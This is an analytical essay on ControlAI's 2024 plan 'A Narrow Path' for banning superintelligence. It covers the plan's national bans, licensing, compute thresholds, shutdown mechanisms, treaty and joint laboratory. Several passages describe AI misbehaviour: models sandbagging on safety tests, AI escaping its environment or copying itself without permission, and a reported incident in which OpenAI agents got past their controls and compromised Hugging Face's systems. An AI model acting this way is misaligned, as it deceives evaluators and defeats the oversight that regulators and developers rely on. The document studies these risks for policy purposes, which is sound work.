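# "A Narrow Path": ControlAI's 2024 plan for preventing superintelligence

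## What the plan is, who wrote it and what it assumes

*A Narrow Path* is a policy plan for preventing the development of superintelligence, AI so far beyond humans that they could not control it. ControlAI, a campaign group that works in Britain and the United States, published the plan in October 2024. *A Narrow Path* asks governments to prohibit superintelligence, to license and limit powerful AI short of it, and to build international institutions that can maintain the prohibition for at least 20 years. It does not ask for an end to all AI development, and work on narrow tools, such as a system that looks for cancer in medical scans, would continue much as before.

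The plan runs in three stages, which the authors number from zero:

- **Phase 0, Safety:** countries immediately pass laws and set up institutions strong enough to stop anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years.
- **Phase 1, Stability:** international institutions keep those measures from collapsing under rivalry between states or under rogue projects.
- **Phase 2, Flourishing:** researchers work out how to measure and predict machine intelligence, and use that science to build "transformative" AI that stays under human control.

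### Authors and organisation

Andrea Miotti, Dave Kasten and Tolga Bilge (2024) announced and summarised the plan in *A Narrow Path*, a forum post of 7 October. In *The Narrow Path*, his notes on a webinar he chaired a month later, David Wood (2024) calls Miotti the lead author. Miotti is ControlAI's founder and chief executive. Bilge appears on its staff list as a policy researcher, and Kasten has signed documents for the group under the title "Policy and operations".

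According to its *About Us* page, ControlAI is a non-profit company limited by guarantee in the UK and a 501(c)(4), a type of non-profit that may lobby, in the US. In its early work, it wrote recommendations for the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park, campaigned over the EU's AI Act and pushed for laws against deepfakes. It has since narrowed its focus to superintelligence, and *ControlAI 2025 Impact Report* (Miotti, 2026) gives its mission as averting the extinction risks that superintelligence poses.

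lgonza, in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, estimates that ControlAI had 9 to 15 full-time staff over 2025 and early 2026. The post's writers disclose that they belong to a community that some ControlAI staff founded. Little information about ControlAI's funding is public. The German parliament's lobby register, Bundestag (2026), has an entry for its Washington address that covers February to December 2025 and lists unrestricted donations of between €110,001 and €120,000, from a single large donor called Secure Future Research. That would not pay a dozen salaries, so the group must have other income, presumably through the British company.

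ControlAI would like much more funding. In *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, Miotti, Amadori and Alfour estimate that $50 million a year would give roughly a 10% chance of an international ban on superintelligence, and $500 million roughly 30%. In the forum discussion *$50 million a year for a 10% chance to ban ASI*, a reader pointed out that, according to a footnote, these probabilities are based mostly on gut feeling. Another replied that people in that community state gut-level probabilities all the time. That is true, but it gives a donor no reason to believe the chance is 10% rather than 1%.

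### What came before

Much of the plan dates from 2023. In "Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)", Jason Hausenloy, Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a single international laboratory for developing advanced AI and a moratorium on such work everywhere else. In "Taking control", Miotti and Akash Wasil kept the consortium and added a global cap on the computing power used to train any AI system. They also wanted developers to show that the risk was acceptably low before running dangerous experiments. In a third paper that year, they turned the cap into a draft treaty.

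The MAGIC paper deliberately left out political feasibility and the legislation a moratorium would need. *A Narrow Path* puts national legislation first and the treaty second. It keeps the joint laboratory but renames it GUARD. The cap on computing power, which was central to the MAGIC paper, becomes one of several measures, alongside outright bans on certain kinds of AI system.

In the announcement, Miotti and colleagues wrote that they had found no other plan that tried to address the problem comprehensively. That was a fair claim in 2024, when there were few such plans, though one reader replied that he had submitted his own to an essay contest the day before. More have appeared since. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), the review behind that forum post, proposes a milder treaty that would require strict oversight of AI development above a computing threshold and let a network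 of government safety institutes pause a project if they judged the risk unacceptable. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, took a stricter approach. In November 2025 its governance team published a draft agreement in fifteen articles, which MIRI's *Summary* (2026) presents as one example of how states could prohibit superintelligence.

### The argument

Miotti explained the reasoning, summarized below, at length in an October 2024 podcast interview with the Future of Life Institute, *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*.

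1. **Superintelligence may arrive soon.** The authors' estimate is three to fifteen years. The low figure follows public statements by people in the field, Sam Altman of OpenAI among them. The high one allows for a world in which simply enlarging models stops paying off and progress has to come from better algorithms.
2. **Nobody can say beforehand what a new model will be able to do.** Developers have "scaling laws", which are observed regularities between the resources that go into training and a model's general performance. These tell a company that ten times the computing power will give it a stronger model. They do not tell it at what point the model will write code as well as a professional, or become good at persuading people. Miotti compares this to the study of heat before anyone had a thermometer.
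3. **Nobody knows how to control such a system.** The dominant method in 2024 was reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training reinforces the ones they like. Miotti likens it to training an animal with treats and a stick. The trainer learns little about what goes on inside, or about how the animal will behave somewhere new.
4. **Building superintelligence in this state of ignorance would probably end in human extinction.**
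5. **So governments must prevent it until a science of control exists.** They have to do so together, because a company that solved the problem would still be at the mercy of a competitor, perhaps in another country, that had not.

ControlAI later explained how the early steps connect to the fourth. In ControlAI's *Response to Office of Science and Technology Policy RFI* (2025), a submission to the US government, Kasten wrote that AI companies intend to hand over much of their research to AI systems once those systems are good enough. Human researchers would then quickly lose relevance, and no company or country would control what came next.

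Even with that mechanism, the argument depends most on its fourth step, from loss of control to extinction, and supports that step least. The step requires that a superintelligence with goals nobody chose would very likely act against human survival. A Narrow Path openly takes this as given and is presented as an answer to what would solve the problem "assuming extinction risk from AI". In the interview, Miotti said he believes people will die if anyone is free to build superintelligence, and acknowledged that others are sceptical. His fallback argument is that a world in which anyone may build it is unstable in any case. That is easier to accept, but it supports strict control of the technology more clearly than it supports a ban.

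The plan's insistence on coordination also depends on the fourth step. Miotti and colleagues want countries to agree on a response, and they warn of the dangers if one power imposes it on the rest. They think agreement should be possible because everyone loses if superintelligence appears, including whoever builds it. Governments that believe this have no reason to race, but a government that thinks it could control a superintelligence does, and its interests no longer match those of the others.

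Gus Docker, who conducted the interview, raised a separate worry that institutions with the power to stop everyone on earth from developing something amount to authoritarian control. Miotti conceded a trade-off but said that states already stop people from building nuclear or biological weapons at home, and few call that totalitarian. He added that if dangerous AI spreads widely first, restoring safety will require surveillance far more intrusive than anything he is proposing.

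### What counts as superintelligence

ControlAI and Miotti have used different thresholds for the AI they want to prevent. In its introduction, "A Narrow Path" describes companies as trying to build AI that would "surpass the collective capabilities of all humans". In the interview, Miotti started with a lower threshold, AI that is smarter than humans across a general range of tasks, and said that in many cases it could also be smarter than all of them combined. ControlAI proposed a still lower threshold to the US government, in a rule that AI "must not surpass human intelligence in general tasks".

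These thresholds are very different. A system slightly better than a capable professional at most desk work would arguably break the 2025 rule, but it would fall far short of the description in the introduction. The argument about losing control is strongest for the higher threshold, but a regulator would probably want the lower one, because by the time a system outmatches all of humanity, there may be nobody able to enforce anything.

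### Why twenty years

Miotti called the number a "forcing function" because it required the authors to check whether each set of measures would hold for that long, instead of settling for policies that might help a little. He compared the exercise to working through a mathematical proof. The number is not based on an estimate of how long a science of control will take.

Miotti justified the 20-year figure by saying that governments are slow, new institutions take years to build, and people habitually underestimate how long complicated projects take. He thought the world could finish the job in under 20 years if it acted with great urgency, but that it should leave a margin. He added that people who have built institutions tend to find 20 years too short, if anything. Docker suggested that the ban should in principle last until the problem is solved, and that 20 years is mainly something for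 people to rally around, and Miotti agreed. It therefore makes sense to read the figure as a minimum, and the plan's success depends on what scientists achieve in the meantime.

He also said that, at current rates, AI short of superintelligence would automate the vast majority of labour during those decades.

### Compute, FLOP and licences

The plan relies on a few technical ideas, including "compute", the computing power used to train or run an AI system. Engineers count compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single calculations such as multiplying two decimal numbers. The size of a training run is the total number of operations it uses, while a data centre's capacity is the number it can perform per second (FLOP per second).

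Under the thresholds in ControlAI's 2025 submission, a developer would need a licence to train a model with more than 10^25 FLOP, and a data centre would need one if it could perform more than 10^17 FLOP per second. A data centre at its limit would have to run at full capacity for a little over three years to complete a training run at the other limit. Finishing much faster would take a much larger data centre, which would need its own licence. Miotti, who compares compute to uranium, considers it the easiest ingredient of AI to govern because such sites are large and expensive and only a handful of firms supply the chips.

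A licence here is permission that a developer must obtain before acting. Under ControlAI's proposal, the developer must satisfy a regulator by presenting detailed plans for managing the risks and for shutting the system down. Ordinary liability law instead lets a company build what it likes and makes it pay if someone gets hurt, which is little use if the harm is extinction.

"A Narrow Path" is concerned with what AI systems can do, and it uses compute as an imperfect measure of that, as Miotti admitted in the interview. Researchers keep finding ways to get more ability from the same number of operations. OpenAI's o1, then a new model, gained much of its ability from extra computation while answering, which a limit on training compute does not cover.

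### How well the premises hold up

Soon after the announcement, a reader of the forum post went through the opening of the plan's introduction claim by claim, checking whether each had reasoning or a reliable source behind it. The results were mixed:

- **Recent history shows that people can create AI to rival humanity.** The footnote led to a *Scientific American* article from March 2023 whose author had given ChatGPT an IQ test and scored it at 155. The reader thought the claim was probably true but that this source could not carry it.
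- **Companies say that superintelligence is a matter of "when", not "if".** The reader accepted this one. The sources were an essay by Avital Balwit, chief of staff to Anthropic's chief executive, and an OpenAI announcement saying that superintelligence could arrive within ten years.
- **An estimate of what building such AI would cost.** The authors called it reasonable and gave no source, and the reader could not tell whose estimate they meant.
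- **Leading figures agree that AI poses an extinction risk.** Mostly supported, by open letters and by statements from politicians and from Altman. But one of the sources, a document known as the Gladstone report, fell well short of showing that the US government recognises the risk.

The reader judged about half of the introduction's claims accurate, and thought this fairly normal for advocacy. Someone who replied shared the doubts about the IQ test and the cost estimate, but objected that the authors could cite weak references and still be trying to describe the world. Another commenter was harsher on the point the reader had let pass, noting that Balwit's essay says she wrote it in a personal capacity and that both sources hedge, with phrases such as "I expect" and "could arrive". That objection seems right, because two hedged forecasts do not show that the industry has announced a certainty.

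None of this weakens the argument much, because it depends on superintelligence being likely enough and soon enough, not on companies having called it inevitable. The paper's estimate of three to fifteen years from October 2024, or late 2027 to 2039, has held up well, and AI progress since then has favoured the early end. Tom Reed, summarising a podcast interview with Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that Irving expects full superintelligence in roughly two to three years. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, also thinks it is only a few years away on current trends, according to Luisa Rodriguez and Elizabeth Cox's summary of his interview on the *80,000 Hours Podcast*. Both men were already worried, so they are not a random sample of experts.

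In 2024 Miotti doubted that the companies had any plan for the control problem. Irving is a little less critical, saying that the leading companies now have broadly similar plans, which could work, but that nobody has a strong argument that they will.

A short timeline strengthens the case for acting but also makes this particular plan harder to carry out. Miotti said that even five to ten years would be a challenging deadline for governments, and that if superintelligence came in three, "we're going to be in real trouble". Two of those three years have now passed. Kokotajlo's group starts from much the same forecast, but its July 2026 proposal, *AI 2040: Plan A*, would instead stretch the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade, with more openness from the laboratories. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the group also wants to spread power over AI across more companies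 and countries. Miotti wants as few actors as possible to handle the most dangerous systems, because each additional one is another chance for something to go wrong.

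## How the plan would stop superintelligence within each country

Phase 0 starts with national law. Each country would ban four kinds of AI system, set up a regulator, and require licences for the largest training runs and data centres. ControlAI's policy brief for lawmakers, *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, condenses these measures into a few pages, and ControlAI also wrote an American version. The two briefs differ from each other and from the plan in a few places where the wording matters.

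In June 2025, ControlAI also invited outsiders to look for weaknesses in the plan's policies. It did this through a "sprint" with Apart Research, which runs short research competitions on AI safety, and reviewers commented on the entries. Few campaign groups invite such criticism of their own main proposal. The sprint was quick, though, and the entries are closer to first impressions than to thorough studies.

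### The ban on superintelligence

The first ban covers any AI that surpasses human intelligence "in general tasks", however little compute went into it. ControlAI also proposed this low threshold to the US government. A program that beats every human at one thing, such as chess, stays legal. In the American brief, ControlAI expects specialised AI to help the economy, the armed forces and public services.

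Under ControlAI's plan, an AI Safety Board would decide when a system is general and capable enough to be illegal. The Board would define the relevant thresholds and capabilities with help from a Scientific Advisory Group. The brief mentions "general intelligence benchmarks" but names none. Under this wording, a strict Board could probably prohibit the best models of 2026, while a lenient one could wait until a system outperformed the leading experts in every field.

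One sprint entrant, Gideon Daniel Giftson, whose summary appears in Longterm Wiki's *Red Teaming A Narrow Path*, went through all six of the plan's Phase 0 policies and began by correcting vague definitions. Giftson also found the policies on AI capabilities technically unsound. Leaving the details to a Board has some merit, since any figure a parliament wrote into law in 2024 would look odd by now, but a company about to spend a billion dollars on training needs to know beforehand whether it will be committing a crime.

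### Unbounded AI and the safety case

The second ban covers "unbounded" AI, meaning any system without a safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system will stay within stated limits. Under this ban, it has to show why the AI will not use what ControlAI calls "capabilities of concern". The ban applies to development as well as deployment, so a developer would need at least an outline of this case before training starts.

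The easiest way to argue that a system is safe is to show that it lacks the dangerous skill. A small translation model cannot design a pathogen, so nobody has to prove that it wouldn't. The developer of a strong general model would have to show that the model won't use the dangerous skills it has. "A Narrow Path" says that nobody can predict what such a model will be able to do or explain how it works inside. The second ban could therefore easily be the strictest of the four, even though it sounds like the mildest. Read literally, it would stop nearly every powerful general model until the science improves, including many that are nowhere near superintelligence.

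Even the easy argument depends on accurate test results. An AI system may "sandbag", or perform below its real ability when tested. According to Longterm Wiki, the sprint's reviewer picked this out as one of the useful points in Giftson's entry. Sandbagging is a serious problem for this ban because a developer could submit its evidence in good faith and still be wrong. The only safeguard against it in ControlAI's brief is the general duty to make the argument "robust".

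ControlAI does not say who judges a safety case, though presumably the regulator does so when it considers a licence. In the American brief, ControlAI accidentally reverses the rule by forbidding AI systems "unless a robust safety case cannot be made", which would permit only systems for which nobody can make such a case. The intended meaning is obvious, but the error matters because ControlAI wrote the text for legislators to work from.

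### AI that breaks out

Under the third ban, an AI system must not escape the environment its developer assigned it. It also must not access external systems or networks to a degree that the regulator considers unsafe, "even with authorisation". An agent that browses the web or sends email with its user's permission can stay legal, but only if the regulator accepts that much access.

The general brief would require that AI not "be able to" escape, whereas the American one would require only that it not escape. A 2026 case recounted in Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) illustrates the difference. OpenAI's agents got past their intended controls and together compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Under the American wording, the offence would have been the break-in itself, but the general wording would have made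 the agents illegal as soon as they were capable of it.

The stricter wording suits the plan better, since a ban that takes effect only after an AI has escaped would do little to prevent superintelligence. But the stricter wording is also far harder to apply, because a model that can find security flaws for a network's defenders has most of the skills needed to attack the network. The regulator would have to decide how much of that skill to allow.

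ControlAI lists "unauthorised replication", an AI copying itself without permission, among the capabilities the regulator should prohibit, but it does not appear in any of the four bans. A copy sent to an outside computer would count as a breakout, but one made inside the developer's own data centre might not.

### AIs that improve AIs

The fourth ban, which has drawn the most argument, would prohibit AI systems from improving or developing other AI systems. ControlAI says the aim is to prevent "runaway AI development out of human control", a danger Kasten also described to the US government.

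When Miotti and colleagues announced the plan, a forum reader who liked the other three conditions argued for dropping this one. He thought it dealt with few dangers the others missed, and that any version strict enough to help would be too unpopular to pass. He preferred a less burdensome plan that reacted more to dangers as they appeared.

The authors asked whether he still thought so after reading the detailed policy, which applies only to what they call "found systems". These are AI systems produced by mathematical optimisation rather than written as code by a person. A neural network is the standard example. Its behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers called weights, which nobody chooses individually. A training program starts with more or less random weights, measures how wrong the network's output is, adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this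 an enormous number of times. The authors said limiting the rule to found systems left most harmless software alone and affected only a very small share of AI activity.

The reader replied that the rule was "still fairly onerous", because ChatGPT and nearly every other useful AI are found systems. He was right. The definition does exempt a good deal of software, including the compilers and scheduling programs that AI developers use every day, so ControlAI's answer rebuts the claim that the ban would catch everything. But it doesn't help a company that wants a language model to write training code, grade another model's answers or produce examples for a smaller model to learn from. The brief goes further than the plan. The plan's rule covers only found systems, while the brief would ban any AI system from improving other AI systems, "particularly those not directly written by humans".

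The ban would disrupt AI research much more now than at the time of that exchange. In 2024, it would have taken a useful assistant away from researchers, but AI has since begun to lead some of the research itself. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic, one of the largest AI companies, estimated that its model Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. These estimates rely on ratings from Anthropic's own models, so the exact percentages deserve some caution, but it is hard to attribute such a large increase over six months to rating errors alone.

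This strengthens the reader's point about popularity but weakens his point about usefulness. AI that does AI research is no longer a marginal danger, and a government that wanted to slow superintelligence would have few more direct ways to do so than restricting it.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, proposes a milder option called "pacing". Policymakers would specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks and set a threshold for them. If a company crossed it, incentives would shift computing power and staff from that research to deploying existing AI or making automated research safer. This would be much easier to pass than ControlAI's rule. But it depends on someone noticing in time that a company has crossed the threshold, and Anthropic's figure rose from almost nothing to a quarter in six months.

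The ban would also slow safety research. *A Path to Human Autonomy*, an essay by another of the plan's forum critics, says that perhaps the best reason for hope is that AI could help solve in months or years problems that would take people decades. It also warns that a group working this way may get things wrong while believing it has got them right. ControlAI accepts slower research to avoid that danger, which is one reason its plan needs 20 years.

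### The regulator and its licences

Several countries set up government AI safety institutes after the 2023 Bletchley summit. ControlAI would turn these into independent regulators with legal powers. The American regulator's leadership would be modeled on the Securities and Exchange Commission. The President would nominate commissioners for staggered terms, the Senate would confirm them, and neither party could hold more than a bare majority of the seats. Fees from the companies it regulates could pay for the agency, as industry fees pay for part of the Food and Drug Administration's work. ControlAI would accept placing the agency elsewhere in government, but advises against the Defense Department and the intelligence services, because legal limits on their dealings with Americans would make it hard to work with American companies.

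The regulator would issue three licences.

| Licence | Who needs it | What the applicant must provide |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Developers training a model with more than 10^25 FLOP | Detailed plans for managing the risks, including shutdown procedures |
| Compute | Cloud providers and data centres operating above 10^17 FLOP per second | Hardware tracking and "know-your-customer" checks on who is using the machines |
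| Application | Developers building products on a licensed model | In the American version, the purpose and the sector of the product |

The application licence covers what happens to a model after training. Developers can make an approved model considerably more capable by modifying it, and the licence would require them to go back to the regulator for approval of such changes. Approval would be automatic for products that add no significant capability. ControlAI says the licence would also stop a company from building a dangerous general-purpose model while seeking approval for one narrow use.

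A developer that does not meet the safety requirements gets no licence and may not proceed. According to the general version of the brief, if a developer breaks one of the four bans, the regulator can withdraw its licences, delete its AI systems and pursue it under criminal law. The plan also lets a regulator break up a company and auction its assets in extreme cases. Neither version of the brief sets a deadline for a decision or describes how a company could appeal. Those are large omissions for an agency that can delete a product worth billions, and the first company to lose a licence would probably go to court over them.

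Giftson's sprint entry also found a "lack of equity" in the licensing framework. The summary in Longterm Wiki does not explain who would suffer, but the usual worry about licensing is that large companies can afford the paperwork and small ones cannot. That worry seems exaggerated for the training licence. The Institute for Law & AI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* lists as an advantage of such thresholds that they spare small companies, universities and individual researchers, who cannot afford training on that scale. The worry is more serious for the application licence, which anyone building on a licensed model would need. Automatic approval would help if a two-person company could complete the form without a lawyer.

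### Compute thresholds and better algorithms

FLOP figures let a regulator assess a model earlier than tests for dangerous abilities would, though it could in principle test every model instead. The Institute for Law & AI points out that developers cannot train a model without compute, and that a regulator can estimate the amount before a training run and verify it afterwards.

Miotti's earlier proposals set stricter compute limits. *Taking control* (2023), which he wrote with Akash Wasil, would require a regulator's approval for training above a "danger threshold" and prohibit all training above a "moratorium threshold". It put this cap at 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the compute at which ControlAI's brief requires a licence. The brief sets no compute level above which training is illegal. It relies instead on the four bans, which apply to models of any size.

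In a comment to Miotti and colleagues, the forum reader who wrote *A Path to Human Autonomy* called this reliance on compute the plan's main weakness. He argued that regulating and monitoring large data centres does not easily block better algorithms, which let a developer build a stronger model under the same compute limit.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. After three years at that rate, each operation achieves what once took 216 (6 × 6 × 6), so a developer who stays just under a fixed threshold of 10^25 FLOP can build what would have required about 2 × 10^27 FLOP when the law passed. If the same rate has applied since the plan came out in October 2024, the threshold is already about fifty times more permissive.

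*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), which Miotti co-wrote, accepts that smaller and cheaper models might one day make a compute threshold unworkable, and says that its proposed consortium should therefore lower the threshold over time. The AI Safety Board in the brief could do this without new legislation, but ControlAI does not say how often it should, or by what rule.

Lowering the threshold would gain some years, though probably not twenty. To keep pace with sixfold yearly gains, a threshold of 10^25 FLOP would have to fall to about 5 × 10^22 after three years. After ten years it would be below 2 × 10^17 FLOP, which a data centre at the brief's licensing limit could perform in about two seconds. The regulator would have to license ordinary office computers well before then.

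Efficiency may not keep improving at that speed, and the plan's other measures would help slow it. Researchers test new algorithms on large computers, and the compute licence would give the regulator some control over these machines. The ban on AIs improving AIs would remove a growing part of the research effort. The compute limits therefore need this ban, the least popular of the four, if they are to stay effective for long. The critic who wanted to drop the ban did not take this into account.

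In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in what models can do. He says that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and that public estimates have typically been too high. The highest threshold in current regulation, which MIRI gives as 10^26, would therefore have missed those models. The plan's lower threshold may still have caught them, as Kaplan doesn't say how far below 10^26 they were. But he also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, which is a reason to keep monitoring data centres even if the total for a single training run becomes less informative.

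*Beyond FLOPs* (2026), a legal article, gives the same warning about existing rules that define AI systems by their training compute.

Developers could also avoid a threshold without any new algorithm. A sprint entry on how the plan would fare in China described a hypothetical laboratory that trains several models, each below the limit, passes an audit and then merges them into one far more capable system. MIRI reports that training spread over many small sites could exceed every threshold now in force or under discussion, and recommends chip tracking and protection for whistleblowers. The four bans would still apply to the resulting model, but a regulator learns about models mainly through licence applications, and the developer would not have submitted one for it.

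### Shutting a system down

If these measures fail, the plan relies on shutting the system down. Licensed developers would already have filed their shutdown procedures with the regulator, and the AI Safety Board could order the shutdown of a model or an application. In an emergency, the government could call on the developer, the company supplying the computing power, or both to carry out the shutdown. Cloud providers would need a working shutdown mechanism of their own, so that they could act if the developer refused or had lost control.

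A reader of the announcement by Miotti and colleagues argued that developers and compute providers might hesitate to shut down a major model when they needed to act within minutes, because doing so would cost them a lot of money. He suggested giving the regulator control of the shutdown switch and letting companies sue for damages if it acted without good reason. He added that perhaps the authors already intended this, through controls built into chips, and that shutdown by the companies was a stopgap until such chips were common.

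The plan calls these controls "hardware-enabled mechanisms". They are functions built into a chip that could confirm its location, report on its activity or stop it from running without permission. Enforcement would then depend less on a company's cooperation, but only for chips that have these functions, and the world's data centres are full of chips that do not. Until those wear out, the regulator needs older methods. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), a survey of ways to enforce a halt, treats tracking the location of AI hardware as essential to many of them, since officials cannot inspect or switch off a machine they cannot find. Giftson would start that oversight when the chips are made, and also criticised the plan for not preparing for "black-swan" events, rare disasters that nobody foresaw.

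Companies have begun to build some of this without a law requiring it. Large AI systems run across many computers, so switching off one machine won't stop them. Axios describes companies experimenting with layers of defence that detect suspicious behaviour, stop the agents responsible and cut off their resources. OpenAI overhauled its procedures after the Hugging Face incident and says it is aiming for "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". An automatic shutdown removes the hesitation that worried the forum reader, at least for problems its designers anticipated. The company still decides what counts as severe, while under ControlAI's proposal the regulator could decide that too.

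## How the plan would hold the ban together internationally

National laws cannot prevent superintelligence if one country capable of building it declines to pass them. Phase 1 therefore adds a treaty, an inspectorate to check that members comply, and a joint laboratory for the most advanced research. In his Future of Life Institute interview, Miotti compared this arrangement to the one that governs nuclear technology.

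### The treaty and its inspectors

The treaty's main purpose is non-proliferation, which means keeping the most dangerous AI systems in as few hands as possible. Miotti expects that a government restricting its own companies would lose patience if it saw other countries rushing ahead. Non-proliferation would also limit "open-weight" releases, in which a developer publishes a trained model's weights so that anyone with enough hardware can run it. Miotti would not allow such releases above some level of danger, because terrorists and rogue states would also get the model.

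An International AI Safety Commission would police the treaty. It would be modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites to check that countries are not diverting material to weapons. The Commission would track stocks of computing power and check that every member licenses its developers and enforces the safety conditions. Members could also monitor one another.

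Miotti did not tell Docker who would run the Commission, how members would vote or who would pay. Voting would probably be the hardest to settle. The United States and China would each want to be able to block a ruling against itself, but an inspectorate that could not rule against either of them would be of little use. The 2023 draft treaty, *An International Treaty to Implement a Global Compute Cap*, left the enforcement agency to later negotiations. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, a proposal that would also confine very high-risk AI to a joint laboratory, at least divides the work among a council that takes political decisions, an agency that does the monitoring and another body that settles disputes.

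### Catching a cheat

Large data centres are hard to hide. Miotti (2026), in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, points out that they use as much power as small cities, and that the Federation of American Scientists tracked the construction of one in the United Arab Emirates with free satellite images. Such images can't show what a data centre's chips are computing, so the treaty would also need inspectors on site or chips with the plan's hardware-enabled mechanisms. In 2024, Miotti said that Yoshua Bengio and others were working on prototypes that could check whether a training run had a valid licence.

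The plan's limit on the size of each data centre would help even without such chips. Nuclear inspectors estimate a country's "breakout time", which is how long it would need to make a bomb if it started today. Inspectors who know a data centre's maximum speed can similarly work out how long a forbidden training run would take there. A government that wanted to go faster would have to smuggle in more chips, which would give inspectors another chance to notice.

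Docker asked what would happen if a government spread one training run over a hundred data centres. Miotti replied that slow connections between sites make this inefficient, and that monitoring and sanctions would address the remaining risk. But a state that wanted superintelligence badly enough might accept the extra expense.

Miotti would use export controls, sanctions and shared intelligence against countries that cheat or don't join. He says NVIDIA designs most of the advanced chips, TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all of them, and one Dutch firm, ASML, builds the machines that TSMC needs. Cutting off the supply would work well against most countries but much less well against China, where Huawei designs AI chips and SMIC manufactures them, as Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) notes. China therefore has to be a member. Toda Peace Institute's *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*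 similarly concludes that rivals in general need to be included, because inspectors have to see the places where the risks are, even outside friendly countries.

Miotti is reluctant to go beyond economic pressure. He told Docker that the alternative to cooperation is war, and that forcing a nuclear power to do anything is "quite tricky". *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published with the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would go further by denying chips to countries outside the treaty and providing for "protective actions" against dangerous projects.

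### GUARD

GUARD, the Global Unit for AI Research and Development, would be the treaty's joint laboratory. Miotti calls it a kind of CERN for AI, after the physics laboratory near Geneva that many countries fund together. GUARD could do more advanced research than private companies could be licensed to do, under the kind of security governments use for military secrets, but it could not build superintelligence. Miotti's example of such research is a far stronger version of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, that would cover most of chemistry and biology.

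The countries that signed the treaty would share the benefits of any result GUARD had shown to be safe. Docker asked why a country such as Nigeria would sign if it might grow faster outside the treaty, and whether it would receive anything, since a discovery that cures diseases may also help someone cause them. Miotti agreed that misuse would remain a problem. GUARD would therefore keep some results secret and release others only to member governments. This is sensible, but Nigeria would be giving up its own projects in return for whatever GUARD judged safe to give it.

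That may not be enough. ICT4Peace (2026) argues that binding rules on extreme risks will not attract broad support unless the same agreement gives countries access to AI, much as the nuclear non-proliferation regime promised them peaceful nuclear technology. Its suggestions include pooled regional computing and help with adapting open models, which a country could keep using even if relations worsened. A promise of access is harder to trust after the Trump administration used export controls to bar foreigners from two of Anthropic's models, forcing the company to disable both, as Miotti recounts in a 2026 essay. A government deciding whether to rely on GUARD would want to know who could block its access in a similar way.

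One reader of the announcement by Miotti and colleagues compared the plan to a Manhattan Project for intelligence, with a ban on competitors and more concern for long-term stability. The comparison is only partly fair, because the Manhattan Project aimed to get a weapon before an enemy did, while GUARD would bring the rivals together. But if China stayed out, GUARD would look very much like a Manhattan Project to the Chinese government.

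Someone in the forum discussion also suggested that GUARD sell stock and API subscriptions (paid online access to its models). This might win over the industry, make GUARD more productive and shorten the dangerous period of the arms race. It would also help fund the laboratory. But shareholders would want GUARD to release products quickly, which would undermine its supposed main advantage over a company, that it has no reason to hurry. Subscriptions would also give the benefits to paying customers, although the treaty promises them to all its signatories.

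An early critic of the consortium idea identified a deeper problem with letting one laboratory exceed the limits. If the limit on companies is so low that exceeding it is clearly safe, governments will want to exceed it for their own projects, but if it is high enough that nobody can be sure exceeding it is safe, the joint laboratory cannot be sure either. GUARD's security would make theft less likely, but it would not help the staff judge whether the next model was safe to switch on. David Wood argued similarly on his blog, dw2, that a careful builder could lose control of superintelligence even without a race, and that even a very secure perimeter can fail. GUARD's own ban on superintelligence is meant to prevent this, but it works only if the staff can tell how close they are to building it.

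GUARD would also concentrate power. Miotti accepts that whoever controls AI able to automate most work will have enormous economic and military power, and says that GUARD exists partly to keep any single country from getting that power. Wood argues in *The Oligarch Control Problem* that the few people who control such systems could be as dangerous as the systems themselves. He says that fear of being usurped would push even good people to protect themselves first. The same could happen inside GUARD, where governments that distrust each other would share the laboratory, and each would worry about what the others' scientists were taking home. Miotti's description does not include the rules that would stop one member from taking over.

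### Phase 2 and the science of intelligence

During these 20 years, researchers would try to build what Miotti calls a science of intelligence, along with a "metrology", or science of measurement. Engineers can calculate the weight at which a bridge will collapse and allow much less than that. If researchers could measure intelligence, and knew roughly how much of it would let an AI system overpower people, governments could set a limit well below that level. They would no longer have to rely on FLOP as a rough substitute.

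Miotti would begin by giving AI systems the same tasks as remote workers and comparing the results. He argues that standard benchmarks mostly show whether one model is better than another, but governments need to know whether a model can do 80% or 90% of a salesperson's job. The plan would also use this comparison in its licensing system. A model that outperformed remote workers would be treated as having crossed a compute threshold, however little compute its developer had used. This is a good way to account for better algorithms, which reduce the compute a model needs, although the best models of late 2026 would probably already trigger the rule for much software work.

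Docker objected that technology usually comes before theory. People built steam engines, watched some of them fail and improved them long before they understood the physics. Miotti replied that a factory can explode without ending human history, so engineers get another try, which they might not get with superintelligence. He pointed out that the makers of the first atomic bomb at least had a theory that let them calculate whether it would ignite the atmosphere. He also thinks the science can develop through experiments on today's systems, before there is a complete theory.

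The other part of Phase 2 is AI that is safe by design. Developers would specify precisely what a system may and may not do, then prove mathematically that it complies. Programmers already do this for some military and nuclear software. Miotti would start with partial proofs that cover only the most important components or hold only under certain conditions, such as a fixed amount of computing power and no internet access.

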